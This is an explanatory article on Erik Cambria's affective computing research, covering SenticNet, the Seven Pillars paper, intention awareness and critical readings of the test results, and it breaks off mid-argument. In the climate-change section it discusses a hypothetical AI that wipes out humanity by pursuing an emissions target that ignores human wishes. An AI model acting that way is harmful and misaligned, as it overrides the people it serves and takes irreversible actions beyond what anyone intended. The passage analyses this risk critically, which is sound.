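# Erik Cambria on trustworthy AI and affective computing

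## Cambria's field and the 2016 editorial on affective computing

Erik Cambria is a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. He works on affective computing, the study and building of systems that recognise, interpret or simulate human emotion. He focuses mostly on opinions and feelings in written language. He argues that such systems need the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. In later, mostly co-authored writings, he adds that people can rely on an AI system only if it also models its users' intentions and can show how it reached its answer.

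### Career and interests

Cambria received his doctorate in computing science and mathematics from the University of Stirling in 2012, after a project funded by a British research council in which the MIT Media Lab took part. According to the biography in the University of Rhode Island's *Sentic Computing*, he then worked at HP Labs India, Microsoft Research Asia and the National University of Singapore's Temasek Laboratories before joining Nanyang as an assistant professor in 2014. He is now a full professor there.

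He also edits the Affective Computing and Sentiment Analysis department, a recurring section of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. He is listed as department editor on the first page of *Hourglass Model Revisited* (2020), which revises a scheme of emotions he had published with two colleagues in 2012. His best-known position paper, *Seven Pillars for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Cambria, Mao and colleagues, 2023), appeared in the same magazine under a different editor, San Murugesan of Western Sydney University, and in a different department, "AI Focus", although its running heads carry the name of Cambria's department.

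Cambria also has a financial interest in this work. The speaker's biography for MIT Media Lab's *Erik Cambria Seminar* (2025) lists two of the companies he founded: SenticNet, which sells sentiment analysis to businesses, and finaXai, which offers "fully explainable financial insights". SenticNet is also the name of his knowledge base, which links everyday concepts to emotions. In *Concept-Level Sentiment Analysis*, a conference tutorial from his Temasek years, Cambria (2014) already set out to teach participants about commercial uses of the technique. So when he writes that purely statistical systems are opaque and that systems with explicit knowledge do better, he is comparing other people's products with his own. He may well be right, but tests by people without that interest should count for more.

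### The terms

Modern affective computing goes back to a 1995 paper and a 1997 book by Rosalind Picard. One example is a program that analyzes viewers' faces, with their consent, during an advertisement and records when they smile or look bored. It is hard to decide when such a program is right. If a viewer feels miserable but smiles, a program that reports "happy" matches what most onlookers would say but is wrong about how the viewer feels. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless readers know whose judgement the researchers treated as correct.

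*OntoSenticNet*, by Dragoni, Poria and Cambria, treats sentiment analysis as a branch of affective computing that sorts text, and sometimes audio and video, into positive and negative. A phone maker does sentiment analysis when it runs thousands of customer reviews through a program to find the unhappy ones.

The polarity of an expression is its positive or negative direction, which researchers often write as a number from -1 to +1. Polarity depends on more than the words present. A reporter for OpenGov Asia, who interviewed Cambria while he was an assistant professor, compares a phone that is "expensive but nice" with one that is "nice but expensive". The two descriptions have opposite polarity because in English the part after "but" usually determines the overall judgment. Sarcasm makes polarity even harder to identify. Someone who says they love deadlines for the noise they make as they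 fly past is using a very positive verb to report missing them. According to the reporter, deep learning can detect the sudden swing from positive to negative that often marks sarcasm, linguistics supplies the sentence structure, and psychology helps because some people are more sarcastic than others.

Commonsense knowledge means the everyday facts that people rarely state because they assume others know them, such as that chairs are for sitting and water quenches thirst. A program that learns only from what people write has to pick up these facts indirectly.

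There are two broad ways to build any of this into a machine. Symbolic AI reasons with explicit concepts and rules. In a semantic network, for example, a link from "beer" to "drink" records that beer is a drink, and a person can read that link and correct it if it is wrong. Subsymbolic AI learns numerical patterns from data. A neural network trained on labelled reviews adjusts many numbers until its predictions match the labels, and a person who inspects those numbers will not easily find one that stands for beer. Neurosymbolic AI combines the two approaches. One design that Cambria and his co-authors use as an illustration turns commonsense facts into lists of numbers and feeds them into a neural network, so that the network can use more than the words of the review. SenticNet describes Cambria's own method as neurosymbolic on the page *Sentic Computing*.

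### The 2016 editorial

Cambria was the sole author of "Affective Computing and Sentiment Analysis," published in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2016. In the abstract, he argues that understanding emotions is an important part of how a person develops, so anyone who wants to emulate human intelligence has to include it. Emotion processing is also closely related to polarity detection, which interests companies, campaigns and investors because they want to know automatically what the public feels about products, political movements and social events. Cambria presents affective computing and sentiment analysis as fields that grew out of these scientific and commercial interests and that draw on human-computer interaction, information retrieval and multimodal signal processing. Cambria, Das and colleagues reused the title and the argument for a book chapter in 2017.

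The inference from human development to machine intelligence is weaker than it looks, because emotion may be essential to how people grow up and still be unnecessary for a machine that plans delivery routes. It does follow that a machine that imitates people or deals with them must handle emotion somehow. A later survey, *The knowledge domain of affective computing*, cites the editorial for two separate points, that emotions matter in communication between people and that they matter in rational learning. The point about communication is easier to defend, because a system that takes the remark about deadlines at face value has misread it, however one defines intelligence.

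In a slide deck, Cambria also cites the editorial for his view that the Web is moving towards a shared social experience, where consumers rely on their peers when they make decisions online. He adds that the Web gained five exabytes (five billion gigabytes) of information from the dawn of the internet to 2003, and was gaining the same amount every two days by the time of the slides. This explains why the matter seemed urgent in 2016, since no company can read that much opinion by hand.

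As for how to do the reading, Cambria and three co-authors, in *SenticNet 4* (2016), cite the editorial for a division of sentiment analysis into knowledge-based and statistics-based systems. The chapter from 2017 has "hybrid approaches" among its keywords, which gives the three-way grouping that is now common in the field:

- Knowledge-based systems look words or phrases up in a resource that people have compiled. They are cheap and easy to inspect, and they stumble over grammar. *Intro to Concept-Level Sentiment Analysis* contains a simple case: a program that spots the word "happy" gets "today was a happy day" right and will probably fail on "today wasn't a happy day at all".
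- Statistical systems learn from examples that people have labelled. They usually classify more accurately, but they need a large set of examples to do it.
- Hybrid systems use both, at the price of more computation. Cambria's own work belongs here.

The abstract gives scientific challenge and business use as the reasons for wanting machines that handle emotion. It does not list requirements for future systems or use the words "trust" and "transparency", so it would be a mistake to cite it as an early case for trustworthy AI.

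### From opaque models to the Seven Pillars

In the OpenGov Asia interview, Cambria names dependency, consistency and transparency as three faults of machine learning. Dependency means that a model needs a lot of training data and is tied to the domain the data came from. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a serious complaint about a car's steering. Consistency is a problem because small changes to a model can change its results. Transparency refers to the black-box problem, in which nobody knows why the algorithm decided as it did. The interview also includes the point that opacity is part of the appeal, since researchers can feed data to a network without understanding the data themselves.

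Some of these complaints have held up better than others. Large language models, neural networks that train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, have greatly weakened the one about dependency. Cambria and colleagues themselves describe in 2023 how such models learn once from a huge general dataset and then adapt to many tasks. The consistency problem was never unique to machine learning, because editing a rule in a symbolic system also changes its results, though that change is easier to trace back to the edit. The remaining complaint is about transparency, which the Seven Pillars paper discusses at length.

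The paper's five authors are Erik Cambria, Rui Mao and Melvin Chen of Nanyang (Chen teaches philosophy), Zhaoxia Wang of Singapore Management University, and Seng-Beng Ho of the Singapore government's research agency A*STAR. Their seven pillars are:

1. Multidisciplinarity: drawing on linguistics, psychology, ethics and other fields as well as mathematics.
2. Task Decomposition: solving the parts of a problem separately before the whole.
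3. Parallel Analogy: keeping several representations of one problem, so that a system can switch when one fails.
4. Symbol Grounding: connecting words to what they stand for. The authors call this the central pillar.
5. Similarity Measure: better ways to judge how alike two things are.
6. Intention Awareness: working out what users are doing and why.
7. Trustworthiness: how far people can rely on a system to work as intended and avoid harm.

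The list of disciplines under the first pillar closely matches an earlier one in *Ten Years of Sentic Computing* (2021), and both include semiotics, the study of signs. The authors call their text a "manifesto", which is fair because they report no experiment and leave the best practices for following the pillars to future work.

Cambria and his co-authors open by complaining that AI research has slid from emulating human intelligence to mimicking intelligent behaviour, because technology companies want products that customers will take for intelligent. They suggest calling the result "pareidoliac" intelligence, after pareidolia, the habit of seeing faces in clouds. They also judged, in 2023, that AI still handled sarcasm, narrative and intuitive decisions poorly. The abstract for Cambria's MIT Media Lab seminar in June 2025 repeats that judgement in the same words. It is better read as a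 verdict on the systems of 2023, because language models had changed a great deal by the time of the seminar.

The diagnosis that matters most for trust concerns features, the properties of an example that a model uses to reach its decision. In older networks with few layers, people designed the features by hand. To rank job applicants, for example, someone had to decide that years of experience should count. A deep network finds its own features in the data. Cambria and colleagues grant that this saves money and time and works better, but they object that the network has no common sense to guide its choice of features and that people cannot see what it chose. They write that people have been taken out of the picture and "they have also been blindfolded". They want to put humanity back at the centre of AI, which they call an anti-Copernican revolution because Copernicus moved humanity out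 of the centre of the universe.

In their hypothetical example, a deep network that selects job candidates may treat gender as an important feature simply because more of the successful examples in its training data are men. They cite no real system. In the earlier interview, the reporter, paraphrasing Cambria, mentions choosing job candidates only as a case where opacity raises ethical problems, and does not mention gender or explain how bias could arise.

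The mechanism also needs an unstated condition, which is that gender must help predict who was hired. Suppose there were 1,000 past applicants, 800 of them men. If the employer hired 80 men and 20 women, most of the successful examples are men, but one in ten succeeded in each group, so gender alone does not help predict who gets the job. If the employer hired 95 men and 5 women, about 12% of the men succeeded against 2.5% of the women. Gender is then predictive, and a network trained to reproduce past decisions can do so better by using it. (The same can happen if the unsuccessful examples come from a different, more balanced pool.) The problem is the difference in success rates, which may come from past discrimination or from something else missing from the data, and the network cannot distinguish between these causes.

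Having people choose the features again would help somewhat. An employer could delete the gender column, but a women's sports club on the CV or a gap in employment can stand in for it. People can also pick bad features, and some employers would have picked gender on purpose. The paper also overstates how far people have left the process. It states that humans no longer control how learning takes place, yet people still choose the training data and the network's training objective, and the paper itself attributes chatbots' behaviour to fine-tuning, a further round of training that developers run deliberately.

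The claim that "we have no way of knowing" about a wrong feature is also too strong. An employer can submit the same application twice with only the gender changed. If the scores differ, the employer knows that gender affects the model's score without looking inside the model. That test misses details that stand in for gender, such as the sports club. Detecting their effect requires comparing outcomes for men and women across many applications, and even a large gap will not show which detail caused it. Cambria and colleagues propose systems that keep a person in the loop or in command, with outputs and reasoning steps that people can read and edit. This remedy would be most useful here, but it would work only if the steps shown actually produced the decision.

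## How commonsense knowledge is used to recognise emotion

Cambria and his collaborators have been building a system whose steps people can read since 2010. The first SenticNet gave polarity scores to about 6,000 everyday concepts, and the seventh covers 300,000. The program translates a sentence into a small vocabulary of concepts that people have defined, then uses those definitions to identify the feeling.

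### From words to primitives

In the Seven Pillars paper, Cambria and colleagues describe a program that first reduces words to their base forms, so "bought" and "purchasing" become "buy" and "purchase". A neural model then groups both with "shop for" and similar expressions under BUY, which is a primitive, a basic concept that stands for many words and phrases with similar meanings. Finally, the primitive is defined using logic. SenticNet's page *Sentic Computing* defines BUY(x) as GET(x) and GIVE($), where GET(x) means going from not having x to having it. The definitions stop at a few "superprimitives" such as HAVE. "Shop for iPhone" and "buy Huawei Mate" both become BUY(PHONE), so nobody has to write an entry for every phone on the market.

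Researchers tried something like this in the 1970s, most famously in Roger Schank's conceptual dependency theory. Cambria, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SenticNet 7*, say that the field dropped such schemes largely because writing the rules took so much work. They use XLNet, a language model, to do much of that work. Their program takes a phrase from ConceptNet, a crowdsourced network of everyday facts, along with a sample sentence. It removes one word and looks for others that could fill the gap. A candidate's score is the product of three similarities: candidate to removed word, candidate to the rest of the sentence, and new sentence to old sentence. One low similarity can therefore greatly reduce the score. A candidate with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 scores about 0.16 and loses to one with 0.6 on all three, which scores about 0.22.

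The authors point out that this method wrongly groups words with opposite feelings, because "he accepted the job" and "he rejected the job" are equally good sentences. A second step therefore compares how closely two concepts connect to 24 emotions in the network. The method then names each group after its most typical member and pairs it with its opposite, as with ACCEPT and REJECT.

The paper's worked example is "Roberta murdered Elmo". (RoBERTa and ELMo are also two language models.) The program unpacks the verb like this:

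1. MURDER means to KILL a person.
2. KILL means to DEACTIVATE a life.
3. DEACTIVATE means to TERMINATE a process.
4. TERMINATE is a superprimitive: something existed and now it doesn't.

SenticNet 7 links that last change to fear and anger towards Roberta and to sadness for Elmo, all of which are negative. Cambria and colleagues write that most statistical models would also label the sentence negative, but only because "murdered" usually appears in negative sentences. Since both methods get the right answer, the example is not evidence that definitions improve accuracy. Definitions might help when a word's usual contexts are misleading, as in "the nurse killed the infection". SenticNet 7 combines verbs with nouns, so "help buddy" and "stand up for homeboy" both become SUPPORT(FRIEND), which is positive. A similar rule for ending something harmful would correctly label the nurse sentence positive.

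The trace is less complete than it looks. For speed, SenticNet 7 stores the shortcut that MURDER is negative and unfolds the derivation only on request. Cambria and colleagues also call the step from words to primitives "fully transparent". This is true of the finished groups, since anyone can check that "murdered" belongs to MURDER. It is much less true of how the groups were formed, because XLNet is a neural network and it is hard to see why it grouped the words as it did.

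### From primitives to feelings

SenticNet needs facts about what makes people feel what. *Ten Years of Sentic Computing* prints a corner of one such table, in which "win lottery" scores 0.991 for causing joy, "cupcake" 0.910 and "rotten fish" 0. To turn links like these into a polarity, SenticNet uses the Hourglass of Emotions, which Susanto, Livingstone and colleagues (2020), in *The Hourglass Model Revisited*, rebuilt around four dimensions:

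- Introspection runs from joy to sadness.
- Temper runs from calmness to anger.
- Attitude runs from pleasantness to disgust.
- Sensitivity runs from eagerness to fear.

Each dimension has three positive and three negative levels, which gives the 24 emotions. The positive side of Introspection, for example, rises from contentment through joy to ecstasy. Surprise is not one of the 24, because it can be positive or negative.

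The polarity of a concept $c$ is the sum of its four values divided by the number of dimensions that are not zero:

$$p_c = \frac{I_c + T_c + A_c + S_c}{|\mathrm{sgn}(I_c)| + |\mathrm{sgn}(T_c)| + |\mathrm{sgn}(A_c)| + |\mathrm{sgn}(S_c)|}$$

Suppose murder scores −0.8 on Sensitivity for fear, −0.6 on Temper for anger, and zero on the other two dimensions. (These values are invented.) Dividing the sum, −1.4, by the two active dimensions gives a polarity of −0.7. The older Hourglass divided by a fixed number, 3 in the authors' example, which would have given −0.47. Susanto and colleagues changed the formula because the fixed divisor made strong single emotions such as grief look mild.

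The new formula also produces an odd result. Because it takes an average, adding anger to fear makes murder *less* negative than the −0.8 that fear alone would have given. This hardly matters for sorting reviews into positive and negative, because the sign stays the same, but it could matter for ranking complaints by severity.

A sentence usually contains several concepts, and SenticNet combines them with rules called sentic patterns, which treat the sentence like an electronic circuit. In "the car is very old but rather not expensive", "old" and "expensive" both have negative polarity. "Very" amplifies the polarity of "old", while "not" flips that of "expensive" and "rather" weakens it. "But" gives preference to one side of the sentence. If it favours the second, as is usual in English, the sentence is mildly positive overall.

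Susanto and colleagues compared the new Hourglass with earlier emotion models on product and film reviews, using the same SenticNet concepts and patterns each time. The new Hourglass did best, and most of the sentences it got wrong contained sarcasm or phrases that matched no pattern.

### Fifteen subtasks and more than one map

The wider design includes sarcasm detection, at least in principle. Cambria and his co-authors call sentiment analysis a "suitcase" problem, a term from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, because it contains many subtasks. They count 15, grouped into three layers. In the invented review "gr8 phone, it died in 2 days", the syntactics layer turns "gr8" into "great" and "died" into "die". The semantics layer identifies "it" as the phone, and would filter out any purely factual sentences. The pragmatics layer has to detect that "great" is sarcastic and "die" is metaphorical,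 then assign the negative polarity to the right target. In the Seven Pillars paper, Cambria and colleagues argue that a model that skips this division has to solve the subtasks implicitly, without having been trained for them.

Splitting the job into steps makes errors easier to find. If the program wrongly labels a reviewer as happy, an engineer can check whether the sarcasm detector or the spelling corrector failed. But errors also accumulate. If 15 steps each worked 98% of the time, independently, all of them would work on only about 74% of sentences. Not every error changes the final polarity, so the loss of accuracy would be smaller. Making sarcasm a separate subtask still requires someone to build a good sarcasm detector.

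Parallel analogy, the pillar about keeping several representations of one problem, also comes from Minsky. For example, joy and sadness are similar in kind, since both are emotions, but opposite in polarity. SenticNet's builders had this problem with "accept" and "reject", and the emotion links are in effect a second representation that separates words the first one grouped together. Cambria and colleagues likewise suggest keeping a knowledge graph to identify what something is and lists of numbers to find what it resembles. They give no rule for detecting when the current representation is failing, which seems like the hard part.

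### What SenticNet 8 changes

Cambria, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SenticNet 8*, keep the three steps but rework the last two. The definition of BUY now includes both parties and the passage of time. Before the purchase, A owns the money and B owns x; afterwards, A owns x and B owns the money. They include time because regret is about the past and hope is about the future. They still write these representations by hand, and only for primitives that carry some emotion.

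The other change affects how the system reaches its answer. A neural network picks out the words that matter most for the sentiment, then selects those whose possible primitives differ most. It replaces them with the primitives from SenticNet 7 that it rates best. A neural classifier then labels the rewritten sentence "positive" or "negative". During training, a swap's weight grows with the square of the probability of the correct label after the swap. Before a constant is applied, a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.81, and 0.6 gives 0.36.

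In SenticNet 7 the polarity follows from the primitive, while in SenticNet 8 a neural network assigns the final label. A person can read the swaps, but the step from the rewritten sentence to the label is as opaque as in any other neural classifier. Training also rewards swaps that lead to the right label, so a swap that gets the meaning slightly wrong can be kept if it helps the network predict that label.

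### The test results

According to Socius' *SenticNet*, a documentation page for a collection of sentiment dictionaries, the developers compared SenticNet 7 with 20 other sentiment dictionaries on 10 datasets, leaving out neutral texts. SenticNet 7 had the best accuracy, ranging from 77.04% to 90.08%. The comparison doesn't show how it would do against a trained neural network.

Cambria and colleagues compared SenticNet 8 with neural networks on three datasets from *Will Affective Computing Emerge from Foundation Models and General AI?* (Amin, Cambria and Schuller, 2023): tweets marked positive or negative, Reddit posts marked for suicidal tendency, and transcripts of 15-second videos in which people had rated the speaker's personality. The baselines include ChatGPT and RoBERTa, a smaller language model with a classifier trained for each task. The last column below is a simple calculation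 of the score a program would get by always giving the more common label.

| Task (test examples) | SenticNet 8 | ChatGPT | RoBERTa | Commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity (359) | 88.80% | 85.51% | 85.07% | 50.7% |
| Suicidal tendency (496) | 99.34% | 92.71% | 97.43% | 66.7% |
| Openness (509) | 67.91% | 46.62% | 66.03% | 65.4% |
| Conscientiousness (509) | 65.97% | 57.40% | 63.72% | 56.2% |
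| Extraversion (509) | 63.19% | 55.23% | 66.09% | 58.0% |
| Agreeableness (509) | 67.86% | 44.86% | 67.42% | 66.8% |
| Neuroticism (509) | 64.53% | 47.29% | 62.17% | 53.8% |

SenticNet 8 wins everywhere except on extraversion, where RoBERTa is ahead. There are several reasons not to make too much of this.

On polarity, SenticNet 8 classifies about 12 more tweets correctly than ChatGPT out of 359, a lead of 3.3 percentage points. If the two systems' errors were independent, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly five points in either direction. On openness and agreeableness, SenticNet 8 barely beats a program that always predicts "high". The suicide labels are based on where each post appeared, with posts from SuicideWatch and a depression forum counted as positive and posts from a teenagers' forum as negative. An impressive score of 99% on this task therefore measures how well a system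 can tell the forums apart.

Some results in the table also cannot be right. Besides accuracy, the authors report unweighted average recall, the average of the shares of "high" and "low" speakers that a system correctly identifies. For openness they give 78.27%. With 333 high and 176 low speakers, that recall requires an accuracy of at least 71.6%, but they report 67.91%. The figures for the other four traits fail the same check. Either the recalls or the accuracies are wrong, so the personality results need correcting before anyone relies on them.

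More basically, the comparison with ChatGPT doesn't isolate the effect of commonsense knowledge. SenticNet 8 was trained on labelled examples for each task, including 1.44 million tweets, while ChatGPT had only a prompt. Cambria and colleagues also don't report a run of the same network without the primitives. *SenticNet 6* had already claimed that combining symbolic and subsymbolic AI beats using either alone for sentiment analysis, and this experiment can't settle that claim.

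*SenticVec* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2024) comes closer to a proper test. It gives each of 388,158 words 19 scores between −1 and +1, one for each of 19 labelled text collections, because a word may be praise in one place and criticism in another. Each score reflects how much the word mattered to a classifier and whether the sentences around it were positive or negative. A network with 26,102 trainable parameters then takes these scores and parts of speech as input. RoBERTa has 124.6 million, about 4,775 times as many (the paper gives the ratio as 1 to 7,723).

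Zhang and colleagues trained on tweets, reviews or financial microblogs, and tested on the same kind of text and on the other two kinds. These are the accuracies:

| Trained on | Tested on | RoBERTa | SenticVec | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Tweets | 86.07% | 84.52% | 88.39% |
| Tweets | Other two | 74.45% | 78.62% | 76.94% |
| Reviews | Reviews | 90.02% | 89.20% | 93.10% |
| Reviews | Other two | 79.83% | 79.84% | 81.57% |
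| Microblogs | Microblogs | 85.45% | 84.91% | 90.19% |
| Microblogs | Other two | 82.62% | 80.85% | 85.26% |

That a network this small nearly keeps up with RoBERTa is a good result. Adding SenticVec to RoBERTa also helps in every row, by about two to five points, and here the comparison is with and without the scores. (The authors also report F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but some of those values are impossible. One is 89.01 on the tweets at an accuracy of 78.04%, where the maximum is about 82.)

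The cause of the gain is less clear. The scores come from 19 labelled collections, so RoBERTa plus SenticVec draws on far more labelled text than RoBERTa alone. Training RoBERTa on the same collections might have helped as much. SenticVec also records how people labelled sentences containing a word, which is useful, but it holds no facts of the kind that define BUY or MURDER, so it isn't commonsense knowledge as Cambria usually means it.

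### Language models on the same tasks

The ChatGPT figures in the SenticNet 8 comparison are older than the paper. The prompts match those in a 2023 study by Amin and colleagues, and the personality accuracies agree to within a tenth of a point. That study used the ChatGPT release of 30 January 2023. The researchers typed in every example by hand, 25 to a conversation, and asked for a "guess" because ChatGPT otherwise often replied that it had too little information. For the tweets, they offered "neutral" as an answer although no tweet in the test had that label, which could only lower ChatGPT's accuracy. It still scored slightly higher than RoBERTa on polarity. It did badly on personality, where three of its five scores were below the 50% expected by chance, but the people who rated personality had seen and heard the videos, while ChatGPT got only the words.

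A few months later, Amin, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *A Wide Evaluation of ChatGPT on Affective Computing Tasks*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 tasks. A chatbot's intensity scores are hard to interpret because the scale is unclear, so they gave the models two texts and asked which was angrier or more positive. The models beat the trained baselines at ranking the intensity of emotions and sentiment and at picking out opinion words. They also did well at detecting toxic comments and signs of stress. They did poorly on sarcasm, personality, subjectivity and predicting which of two tweets had more retweets.

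The retweet task is a strange measure of emotional understanding, because much of the answer depends on who posted the tweet. The sarcasm result is more relevant, but the models were instructed to give only a label, and working through what the speaker could plausibly mean may help to detect sarcasm. Both models were also March 2023 versions.

In 2025, the abstract of Cambria's MIT Media Lab seminar still listed sarcasm and narrative among AI's weaknesses. The 2023 results supported the claim about sarcasm at the time, but the abstract gives no newer scores. None of the tests above measured how well AI understands narrative.

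*Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Cambria co-wrote, still lists misread context and limited emotional reasoning as problems for systems built on language models. The survey concentrates on publications from 2017 to 2025, so this criticism partly concerns older models. Testing whether it applies to current models would require giving one the same sarcasm examples, letting it reason before answering, and comparing its results with those of SenticNet 8. If SenticNet 8 did better, that would be evidence that explicit knowledge helps, but the older evidence is not enough to expect that result.

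Hybrids can still beat large models on some emotional tasks. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Personalized Emotional Intelligence in Generative AI through Symbolic Affective Reasoning*, built a system that edits a picture to make the viewer feel better or worse, using readable rules about which objects and scenes evoke which feelings. It succeeded on the first try 74.90% of the time, against 69.42% for a baseline built on large multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. In a separate comparison, the two did about equally well on positive feelings, and the hybrid did better on negative ones. Lin and Zhang suggest that safety rules may stop the commercial models from producing distressing images, which would explain some of the hybrid's lead. Evoking a feeling with a picture is also a different task from recognising one in a sentence.

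### Accuracy and inspection

Cambria and his co-authors tend to claim both that explicit knowledge makes a system more accurate and that it lets people see why the system decided as it did. Either claim could be true without the other, and the evidence for the first is modest. SenticVec helped a 2019 language model, perhaps because it brought in more labelled data, and SenticNet 8 beat an early ChatGPT that had no training on the tasks. Cambria and colleagues also argue that language models lack access to what speakers intend, but that argument concerns understanding and does not imply any particular score.

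The second claim doesn't depend on the results of these comparisons. If SenticNet 7 classifies a review as negative because of one concept, a person can find the concept, read its definition and change it. This would be useful even if a language model were slightly more accurate, for example to a company that must explain to a customer why it flagged a message. SenticNet 8 and SenticVec allow less of this inspection and correction, since the final decision in both comes from a neural network.

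Primitives are useful because many expressions share them, but this also makes them risky to edit. Someone who changes the polarity of BUY to fix one odd review also changes it for "purchase" and "shop for". Such a mistake is easier to trace when the rule is visible, but the editor still has to think of all the other sentences that use it.

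## Why a system should model what people intend

A program that turns a sentence into BUY(PHONE) records the purchase but not the reason for it. The buyer may want a birthday present or a replacement for a stolen phone, and a helpful reply would be different in each case. Cambria worked on this problem with the researcher Newton Howard ten years before the Seven Pillars paper.

### From position and speed to purpose

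They started from situation awareness, which researchers have used to study pilots, soldiers, medical staff and drivers. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review across several fields, describes the three levels of the standard model: perceiving the surroundings, understanding them, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a driver sees a ball roll into the road, realises that children are playing nearby and expects a child to run after it.

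Howard and Cambria (2013), in *Intention awareness*, argue that computer systems for situation awareness concentrate too much on raw quantities such as the position and speed of objects. These measurements leave a lot of uncertainty when people are in control, because they don't capture a person's reasons for braking or turning. Howard and Cambria want systems to track people's intentions as well, by analysing the meaning and emotion in the information about them. They argue that this would give users less information to deal with, without reducing effectiveness.

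*Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea of modeling what people intend to teams of people and machines. In one scenario, a base commander works with a swarm of surveillance drones that plan their own flights and choose what to report. If they report everything, the commander has too much to read. To leave things out safely, the software needs some idea of what the commander is trying to do. The researchers built a simulated prototype, but only as a proof of concept.

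Howard and Cambria overstate the contrast with situation awareness. The driver who expects a child to chase the ball is already guessing what the child wants, and the third level of the standard model can include that guess. Their criticism applies more to the software of the time than to the concept. *AI Awareness* (2025), a review, divides the concepts differently and lists social awareness as a separate type. Its example of situational awareness is a surveillance system that combines sound and video to work out that the wind, not an intruder, made a noise.

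*Sentic Neurons* (Howard and Cambria, 2020), a patent that extends the idea, divides intentions into strategic and tactical ones. A strategic intention is the fixed end state someone wants, and a tactical intention is a single step towards it, which can change at any time. The model comes from military orders, where the commander's intent should still apply even if the plan of action no longer does.

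The patent's everyday example is a driver in a car park, who has to keep track of the other cars and what their drivers want. If the car ahead suddenly swerves, the move looks random to a driver who has followed only its course, but one who has realised that the other driver is also looking for a space will be readier for it. In the patent's terms, the other driver's strategic intention was always to park, and only the tactical intention changed when a space came free.

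The patent is much vaguer about the software. The program combines meaning and emotion with earlier events to build an "event space" from which it can infer intentions, but the patent gives no formula for the inference. Each module's output becomes a point with, for example, 100 coordinates, and the system merges these points over time. People can understand a strategic intention such as "hold the bridge" but not a list of 100 coordinates, so this design gives up some of the openness that Cambria asks for elsewhere.

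The 2013 abstract presents an argument and reports no experiment. The patent reports results, but they concern personality. Of about 3,600 concepts frequent in a collection of Facebook posts, about 150 correlated "extremely highly" with extraversion. The inventors give no threshold for that phrase. At the usual 5% significance level, around 180 of 3,600 unrelated concepts would appear correlated by chance, so the count alone is weak evidence of a real link. The inventors also write, without giving figures, that their algorithm detected extraversion and conscientiousness more accurately.

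In 2026, Chung, Isele and colleagues carried out something like a test of the parking example. Their self-driving car drops off its passengers, looks for a space and negotiates for it with other vehicles. Their method explicitly predicts the other drivers' intentions, and it beat existing methods on prediction accuracy, social acceptance and task completion. This supports Howard and Cambria's main point but only half of their proposal, because the program learns intentions from how the cars have moved so far. It still relies on position and speed, though over a longer period, and does not analyze anyone's feelings.

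### The intention pillar of 2023

By 2023, the intentions that matter are usually the user's. Cambria and colleagues complain that AI models offer everyone the same solution, whatever their beliefs, goals and preferences. This was already an exaggeration, since a chatbot will change its answer if the user states a goal. The researchers want systems to apply theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others, and to fall back on a profile of the user's personality or persona where this is impossible.

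Suppose someone asks an assistant at 5:40 when the pharmacy closes, and the answer is six. An assistant with theory of mind would also infer that the person wants to buy something and believes there is still time. If they live half an hour away, the assistant should say that they won't make it and suggest a pharmacy that closes later. A user profile might record that the person is anxious and prefers short answers, which would help the assistant choose its tone but not work out what the person is trying to do.

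Profiling is a poor substitute for modelling what people intend. Howard and Cambria write in the 2020 patent that it is hard to separate what comes from someone's personality from what comes from their state of mind at the time. A fight involving a man with a long history of aggression needs a different explanation from a sudden outburst by a docile one, but a profile covers only lasting traits. Programs are also bad at building such profiles from short texts, as SenticNet 8's weak personality scores showed.

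Emotion can show which of several goals a person has. The Seven Pillars paper cites a 2023 framework that models intention through motivation and affect together, to improve how robots deal with people. Seng-Beng Ho, a co-author of the Seven Pillars paper, developed the framework with others, building on conceptual dependency theory, Schank's scheme from the 1970s. For example, a patient might tell a care robot to leave the light on. The immediate goal is clear, but the motive isn't. The light should stay on all night if the patient is afraid of the dark, but if they want to read, the robot can switch it off once they are asleep. A robot that detected the fear would leave the light on, whereas one that only parsed the command would have to guess. Cambria and his co-authors give the framework one sentence and report no results, so it illustrates the idea without showing that it works.

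### An AI that tries to solve climate change

The pillar also requires commonsense knowledge that includes a model of basic human beliefs, desires and intentions. This is meant to prevent miscommunication and unintended consequences, such as an AI accidentally wiping out humanity while trying to solve climate change.

The paper doesn't explain how this would happen, but the usual reasoning is that human emissions equal the number of people multiplied by the average emissions per person. Emissions would fall to zero if either number did, and an instruction to eliminate emissions doesn't rule out killing everyone. Nobody would think to add "and keep everyone alive", because people want a stable climate so that they can go on living. Commonsense is supposed to supply that missing condition.

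Modeling what people intend would stop an AI from killing everyone to end climate change if the problem were a misunderstanding. But any current chatbot can explain that a request to stop climate change is not a request to kill everyone. The knowledge has to affect the system's choices. A chess program with access to an encyclopedia article on how much people hate losing would still play to win, because nothing in its objective refers to the article. An AI could likewise have an accurate model of human desires and pursue a target that ignores them. To prevent the disaster, designers would have to make the system reject plans that conflict with the model, or ask people before acting on them. Cambria and colleagues don't describe such a mechanism in the intention pillar, although their general call for a human in command would support asking people first.

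### Expressions and intents

Cambria and his co-authors also have an argument that language models cannot recover intentions at all. They take it from a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Let $E$ be the set of expressions in a language and $I$ the set of communicative intents, the things that people use expressions to get across. Meaning is then a set of pairs:

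$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

The set $E \times I$ contains every possible pairing of an expression with an intent, most of them absurd. The subset $M$ contains only the pairings that hold in the language. Understanding an expression $e$ means recovering the intent $i$ paired with it in $M$.

Suppose a customer sends a phone company the message $e$, "Great, another update." The customer's intent could be $i_1$, to tell the company that they are pleased, or $i_2$, to complain that updates keep breaking the phone. $M$ contains both $(e, i_1)$ and $(e, i_2)$, but not the pair of $e$ with an intent to order a pizza. If the customer is being sarcastic, a program that arrives at $i_1$ has misunderstood the message even though it read every word correctly.

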